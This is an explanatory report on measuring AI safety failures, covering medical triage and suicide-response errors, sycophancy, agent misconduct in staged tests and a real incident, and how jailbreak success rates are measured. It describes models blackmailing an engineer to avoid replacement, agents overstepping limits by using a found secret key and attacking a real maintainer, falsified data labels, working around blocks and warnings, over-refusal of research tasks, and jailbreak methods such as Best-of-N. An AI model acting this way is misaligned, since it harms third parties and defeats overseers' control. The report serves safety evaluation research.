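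### Medical emergencies that don't look like emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it could triage, or decide how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department.

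The model recommended the right level of care in 93.0% of its responses to semi-urgent cases, but in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be under-represented in the training data. A reviewer made a similar suggestion in the paper's published *Peer Review File* (2026).

A shortage of emergency examples can't be the whole explanation, though. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. All the failures in the main test involved either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, at a stage when the patient could still seem fairly well. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of failing ventilation but discounted it because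 the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". If scarce data caused these failures, the scarce examples were probably emergencies that still looked mild.

The 52% failure rate is also fragile. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that all 64 emergency responses came from variants of four descriptions, and that 28 of the 33 failures concerned asthma. They gave the four original descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed the format.

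| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Chosen from four letters, under exam-style rules | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text failure on the rewritten cases was advice to be seen the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers were conditional. For example, a patient with possible ketoacidosis would be told to check their levels immediately and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed 23 answers from the wider test rated 20 of them clinically safe.

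This is a convincing reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, but it doesn't show that the models handle emergencies safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how judges scored it. They also tested the models outside the ChatGPT Health product. A conditional plan works only if a frightened or confused person carries it out, and none of these tests included a second turn of conversation.

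Chatbots still missed emergencies in later tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, as they did in nearly every other case, so users could not have identified the errors from the stated confidence.

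### Danger that a message only implies

The pattern appeared to reverse for questions about suicide, where models handled the extremes of risk well and the middle badly. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, and colleagues had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions on a five-point scale of risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that the researchers put each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, producing 9,000 responses.

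None of the models directly answered any very-high-risk questions about suicide, and GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But on high-risk questions, GPT-4o mini answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that, across the models, the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones.

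How explicit the danger is can explain both patterns. The models did well on stroke and on explicit requests for help with suicide, but worse on early ketoacidosis and on questions about suicide phrased as requests for statistics, where they had to infer the danger. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies were not designed to be compared.

A thoughtful direct answer could be the best response to one of the medium-risk questions, which came from someone who had suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. WTTW News' *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025) notes that the researchers didn't attempt to rate the quality of the replies. The study therefore shows that the models didn't separate intermediate levels of risk as clinicians did, but it doesn't show how often their answers did harm. McBain's team ran the study in 2024, on models that their developers have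 since replaced.

A model's safeguards can also miss implied danger, or even explicit danger surrounded by reassuring detail. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it a description of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide.

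The researchers tested 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, and only four triggered the banner. Only one of the six in which the patient had active thoughts and a method in mind triggered it. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method. In the 27-year-old's case, the model's advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was within the range the physicians accepted, so the clearest failure was in the safeguard around the model.

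Signs of danger may also be scattered over several messages, none of them alarming on its own. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, summaries of safety-relevant context and reported that its safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. This suggests that missing context had caused a good share of the failures.

### Agreeing when caution is needed

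Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like being agreed with, so a model can learn to agree too readily, which is called sycophancy. This does little harm when someone wants encouragement about a poem, but a person who has lost touch with reality may need the model to disagree.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the message as playful, and could then reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. This failure combines the model's agreeableness with a danger that the user reveals only indirectly, without asking for help.

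Research on psychosis suggests that the problem is real but doesn't show that agreeableness causes it. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT in a *JAMA Psychiatry* study often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use.

The ChatGPT Health test came closer to isolating the effect of other people's opinions. Half the versions of each case included a remark from a friend or relative that was either falsely reassuring or falsely alarming. Where physicians considered two adjacent levels of urgency reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that occurred with a remark stayed within the acceptable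 range. The remarks had no significant effect on cases with one correct level. Other people's opinions swayed the model mainly when the decision was already close, which is weaker evidence than if the model had agreed with a remark despite an obvious danger.

Models may also judge replies to someone in crisis too generously. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes another 2025 study by McBain's team, which used 24 hypothetical scenarios. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all rated possible responses as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did, by 0.61 to 0.86 points on average. Claude still scored better overall than trained mental health professionals, so a model can know a good deal and still be too lenient.

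### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, the model correctly offers a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

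Over a long conversation, the training has less influence on the replies, although the network's parameters don't change. Both explanations for gradual escalation, autoregressive consistency and too few long conversations in safety training, could apply here without an attacker. After 200 warm, agreeable exchanges, a sudden change of tone fits the preceding text poorly, even when the person needs one.

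Longer conversations would be riskier even if the model didn't get worse as they went on, because each reply is another chance to fail, much as an attacker is more likely to succeed with more retries.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. It chose these conversations because they were more likely to produce failures, so reliability in ordinary long conversations should be higher. But it matters a lot whether the 95% refers to whole conversations or to single replies. If each reply is 95% reliable and failures are independent, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would have no failures.

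The best-known legal case about such conversations is a wrongful-death suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. They filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on the day OpenAI published its August statement. They allege that ChatGPT guided their son in planning and carrying out his suicide, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports. The complaint is one side's account and can't establish how the model behaved or what caused the death. OpenAI's statement didn't name the case but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In its court answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It has since reported that a court coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

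### When refusing is the failure

Making models more cautious doesn't remove these failures, because too much caution also harms people. Someone who tells a model that they are suicidal and receives only a refusal may not tell anyone else. The model also misses the chance to ask whether they are in immediate danger or to put them in touch with a person who can help. The size of this harm is hard to measure because people who give up leave little trace in the data.

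OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. A flat refusal only withholds the instructions. In McBain's 2024 tests, models that didn't answer generally suggested a friend, a professional or a crisis line. But Gemini was the least likely to answer questions, including those about basic medical statistics, and McBain thought Google might have "gone overboard", The Standard reported.

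Too much urgency can also be unhelpful. The 2026 review of suicide risk assessment describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the risk was. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by sending people to a routine appointment they didn't need, and sent none of them to an emergency department. Over-triage like this does much less harm than a missed emergency, but a service that always recommends urgent care doesn't help people decide when to go.

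Sometimes a model follows its developer's instructions exactly, but the instructions are wrong. OpenAI says that it used to specify a single ideal behaviour for all users, and later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. A model that followed the original rule perfectly could still have failed a 15-year-old. A model can also follow a correct rule and fail because its information is outdated. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT consistently gave an old hotline number instead of the current American one, 988.

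Compliance scores can't reveal a bad rule, because the judge grades replies against the same rule. Checking the rule requires outside judgement, and experts often disagree. Clinicians rating replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a doctor re-examined 15 contested answers and chose an urgency level within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. Most of ChatGPT Health's recorded failures involved one asthma patient, and the doctor doubted that this patient had to go to an emergency department.

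## Agents that meet a rare high-stakes choice

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending email or changing files, and works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A bad reply usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can do harm before anyone checks its work, for example by deleting the wrong database.

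### Harmful requests and harmful opportunities

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an agent can do harm without receiving one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and, without asking permission, used it to read Slack messages as that service.

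The request was harmless, so the agent had nothing to refuse. It then met a harmful opportunity, a situation partway through a harmless task in which a harmful action would help complete the task. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". OpenAI attributes most of this conduct in coding work to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

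The opportunity is often partly the agent's own making, since Astra found the key only because it had looked through the settings. This changes the formula for expected harm. In a conversation, D(x) mostly reflects what people send. For an agent, x is the whole situation, including the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. Let R(x) be the average number of times that a task brings the agent into situation x. Over N tasks,

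expected harm = N × Σ R(x) p(x) h(x)

where p(x) and h(x) now refer to a bad action instead of a bad response. R(x) depends on the agent as well as the tasks. An agent that gives up after three failed attempts never meets the choices that a more persistent one meets on its thirtieth.

A staged test puts the agent in a constructed situation, so it measures p(x) but gives no information about R(x). Suppose an agent acts badly in 30% of staged runs. At that rate, a million real tasks would produce an average of 300 bad actions if one task in 1,000 leads to the same situation, but 0.03 if one in ten million does.

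### Staged conflicts in a simulated company

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. It grew out of an experiment described in the Claude 4 documentation, which Willison quotes in a piece also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer.

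Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. The models had only harmless business goals, and they could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers varied whether a model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the model faced replacement. A chart from the study, reproduced in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), marks a problem in every combination except the one with neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer behaved maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

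According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), these models would normally refuse harmful requests. Yet some of them chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage without being asked. This is fairly direct evidence that training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop them from choosing harmful actions on their own.

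The scenarios were contrived. An agent in real use would rarely find both a notice of its replacement and evidence of an affair by the person responsible for it, and would even more rarely have no harmless option. This is a strong reason not to treat the results as a deployment rate, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. It is a weaker objection to the study itself, which aimed to find dangerous behaviour before it did any damage. Contrivance could also distort p(x) itself if models recognise a test and behave differently. The error could go in either direction, and a comment under the LessWrong summary of *Agentic Misalignment* raises the possibility that models eagerly act unethically in scenarios nobody has tried yet.

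Later staged tests, using different scenarios, found much lower rates for some models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused the research tasks outright, so they had no opportunity to sabotage those tasks.

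Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate it would have done so in about 34, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. Apollo cautions that Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's character.

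### An opportunity that nobody staged

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally gave agents opportunities to cause harm while measuring how well they could solve hacking challenges inside simulated networks. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers to see the models' full ability (*Incident Report*, 2026).

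AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code.

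The percentages are less reliable than they appear because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the first agent's conduct increased R(x) for the later ones.

AISI's set-up contributed to this. The challenges were hard, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt made it look as though the agent couldn't succeed without going outside the task. In other runs, agents went outside the task even though they had what they needed to succeed without doing so. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed this explanation.

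The agent considered whether its surroundings were real and concluded, in reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably genuine. It still treated the developers it had found there as part of the exercise.

In follow-up experiments in October, Anthropic examined that decision by restarting models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI's original report describes only one such attack in 43 full runs of Mythos 5, or about 2%. The two figures are compatible because the replays measured p(x) at the moment of choice, while the full runs combined it with the chance of reaching that moment. Mythos 5 probably seldom faced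 the choice in the full runs, so the 2% figure alone could lead someone to conclude wrongly that it usually resists this temptation.

AISI also edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It wrongly described real targets as simulated but never described simulated ones as real, which AISI calls motivated reasoning.

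This makes it hard to blame the attack on missing information, although a model that expects a test to contain false statements might not have believed the correction. As in some jailbreaks, the model recognised the harm but went ahead anyway.

### Why the rate depends on the situation

AISI turned the July incident into a staged test and ran it on Astra before the model's release. The agent faced a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of its actions, so it could not reach any real system. With its classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told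 not to* (2026).

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on how often Astra attacked outside targets. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's 29.2% figure, reports another round of the test. In that round, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. An estimate of the deployment rate based on this test would therefore vary about thirtyfold with how carefully people word their instructions.

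It would also depend on whether a person is supervising the agent. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A supervisor could have refused, but an agent running unattended might get only a similar automated reply.

OpenAI's own tests, also run without the usual safeguards, rank the two models the other way round.

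| Staged situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system planted near a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in adversarial office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

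The reversal may partly reflect skill, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a less capable agent may try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than its predecessors, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Training may also matter. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and that training may carry over to an off-limits system beside Astra's assigned target but not to a stranger's software project. p(x) depends on the situation as well as the model, so a single staged test is a poor basis for calling one model safer than another.

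### Ordinary work

Tests built from real tasks contain opportunities for harm only as often as they arise in practice. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each generate a new one with simulated tools. An automated monitor checked for severe misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%, or about one task in 1,600) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

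Astra's rate in AISI's simulation was more than 400 times higher. The two tests count different behaviour, but we would expect a gap that large if most tasks never offer a serious opportunity. The replay figure combines R(x) with p(x), so it is much closer to a deployment rate. It still leaves out part of R(x), because other models wrote the earlier steps. Astra faced the situations those models had got into and could create its own only in the final turn. OpenAI also warns that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers.

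Opportunities can arrive in clusters, which makes R(x) hard to estimate from an average. After finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four came from evaluations built by one partner. A configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. The average rate of four in 9.2 million is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in another badly configured batch.

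### How much harm follows

AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from any of its 19 cases. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that several cases narrowly avoided harm and that this depended on human vigilance. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed an incident outside that test, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

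Greater ability can raise h(x) even while p(x) falls. In a later AISI skill test without internet access, Astra took over a simulated company network in all 11 runs that it finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Because of a setup error, the newer models started further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. Astra drew about half as many severe flags as Sol in OpenAI's replayed tasks, but its expected harm is higher if its failures do, on average, more than about twice as much harm as Sol's.

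## Measuring resistance to attack

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the tester's choices as much as on the model. Testers usually take a set of harmful requests, allow up to k tries on each, and calculate

ASR(k) = (requests for which the judge marks at least one of k replies as harmful) / (all requests in the set)

Some testers count each attempt separately instead, which gives a lower figure for the same replies. Either figure means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts, the set of requests, the judge, the attack budget and which safeguards were on.

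Safeguards alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search found. OpenAI measured the share of tasks the model completed in CyberGym, a collection of hacking problems. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in OpenAI's initial test, and on none after the company strengthened the safeguards.

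The choice of requests can matter just as much. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. An average over all harmful requests would hide it. (An ASR also counts every success equally, so the severity of the replies needs a separate scale.)

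### Many varied tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how the number of tries affects an attack's success. Its program randomly changed a request's spelling and capitalisation, sent it, and repeated this until it got a harmful reply or had made N tries. Of 159 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 tries, at a cost of $9. Companies have since replaced these models, but the way success grows with N is still useful.

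At 500 tries, randomly altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unchanged ones, so the changes helped beyond giving the attacker more chances. When the researchers resent an altered request that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. The attacker is drawing from many inputs with different values of p(x) and can move on to the next one.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth with a power law:

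−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants for a given model and type of input. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR). This curve gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. The researchers fitted curves to the first 1,000 tries and used them to predict success rates at 7,200 or 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

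The success rate would rise much faster with repeated tries if all requests were equally hard. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of working on each try and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average chance per try is about 5%, but only 55% of the requests will have succeeded after 100 tries, compared with more than 99% if every request had a 5% chance. The easy requests succeed early, and the attacker then spends the remaining tries on the hard ones.

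Averaging over requests of varying difficulty can produce a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that Best-of-N results follow a clean one. Other researchers had reported that growth becomes exponential at large N, which the paper finds consistent with an effect of small datasets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, there is no longer a mix of difficulties to slow the curve. Hughes and colleagues checked their forecasts over about one order of magnitude, so extending the same curve to a million tries would be much riskier.

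### Attackers who adapt

Best-of-N does not use information about why an attempt failed. A capable attacker reads the refusal, guesses what triggered it and changes the next attempt accordingly. A fixed test set therefore gives only a lower bound on weakness. The tester looks for the worst result on a list of attacks, but an attacker can use that list and anything else the budget allows, so the system may be vulnerable even if every attack on the list fails.

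A public list also becomes less useful as developers patch the exact prompts on it. A system may then score better while remaining vulnerable to slightly different versions. The 0% that OpenAI reported after strengthening its safeguards applies to one jailbreak the company already knew about, and does not measure how often a new one would succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that every model failed at least once. Each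 model faced about 21,000 attacks on average, so at least one failure was likely. The contest is therefore better evidence of whether a large group of determined attackers can succeed than of how easily they can do so.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of breaking each company's safeguards. The team built attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources and a few of their own. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves. The others add a persona or a claim of authority, change the text's encoding or format, or send a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them)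 put together another 500.

They ran these against 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical content that has little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To avoid running every attack on every request, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

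| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The team also found none for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The difference between companies is far too large to be due to chance, and developers could have read about most of these attacks.

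On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. The expert did best in the same domains as random search, which suggests that random search is a low-effort way to find where a system is weak, though it badly understates how weak.

The dollar figures are less certain than the counts. FAR.AI got $58 and $278 by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants one jailbreak, tests each candidate on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. That attacker would spend $102–206 on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either model. For Grok's cyber domain, the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24, while the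 one-jailbreak model gives $206. Both methods rank the companies in the same order, assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, and count only the cost of the queries.

The $14,200 figure needs even more care because it is an estimate from a statistical rule of thumb. Nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would. Someone drawing from the same pool would then have to test more than 300 attacks, on average, to find one that works. The estimated price therefore depends on how long FAR.AI kept looking. If it had searched twice as long and still found nothing, the price would have roughly doubled with no change to the model. The price also doesn't apply to someone who searches in another way.

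FAR.AI sent its attacks through the companies' commercial APIs, so the results describe whole systems. Anthropic's safeguards blocked all the harmful requests sent to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak before the model could reply. Fable's clean record is therefore good evidence about the system but very weak evidence about the model's own safety training. Nearly all the chemistry requests sent without a jailbreak reached GPT-5.6 Sol, so its record in that domain depended on its own refusals or on safeguards that act later.

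### How long an expert needs

AISI measures resistance by how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the newer one took more than seven hours. Times for models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, and the team had broken every model it had tried.

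He called the measure rough. It reflects human ingenuity, which automated tests mostly miss, but it also depends on one team's skill and some luck. The team's methods also keep improving, so a model that takes seven hours to break this year is probably more resistant to attack than one that took seven hours two years ago.

AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 appear to contradict FAR.AI's. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after its system card came out. FAR.AI also found nothing for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had already developed a jailbreak for that model in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI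 had flagged.

Both sets of results can be true because the attackers were different. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. AISI's testers could adapt, and OpenAI also gave them the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each classifier's verdict in real time. With that feedback, a tester can see which layer stopped an attempt and work on that layer alone, while an outsider who gets a blocked reply has to guess which layer blocked it.

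The systems weren't quite the same either. FAR.AI tested Sol after launch, by which time OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the fixes probably blocked some known jailbreaks but not every jailbreak of that kind.

A skilled attacker without the inside view would probably need longer than AISI did, but neither test shows how much longer. Such an attacker might still spend less than $14,200. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, not counting queries or the years spent learning the trade. FAR.AI's test is better for comparing companies, since each faces the same attacks, and it can expose a system that lacks defences its competitors already use. AISI's result is more informative about whether systems can withstand a serious adversary, and so far they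 can't for long.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's rare false alarms add up over thousands of altered versions of a request, just as they do when researchers resample the unaltered request. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by reading every reply their automated judge flagged.

FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed, and compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The false alarms hardly matter here, because an attack must appear to work on three quarters of the requests. But the misses make that threshold much harder to reach. At those average rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

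The judges did worse in biology, missing 20 of the 60 successful attacks in the labelled sample. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% and fail the test. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same judges passed ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, and the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model replied. The labelled sample contained no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so the judges' miss rate for those is unknown. However, the people who labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful attacks, so the judges probably didn't miss many.

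Judges also differ. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two datasets had 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with 85.5% of the human labels. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR of 26% is fairly close to the human figure of 22% because many of the errors cancel out. They might not cancel out after a developer alters the model's style of reply, so the ASR could change even if the model were no safer.

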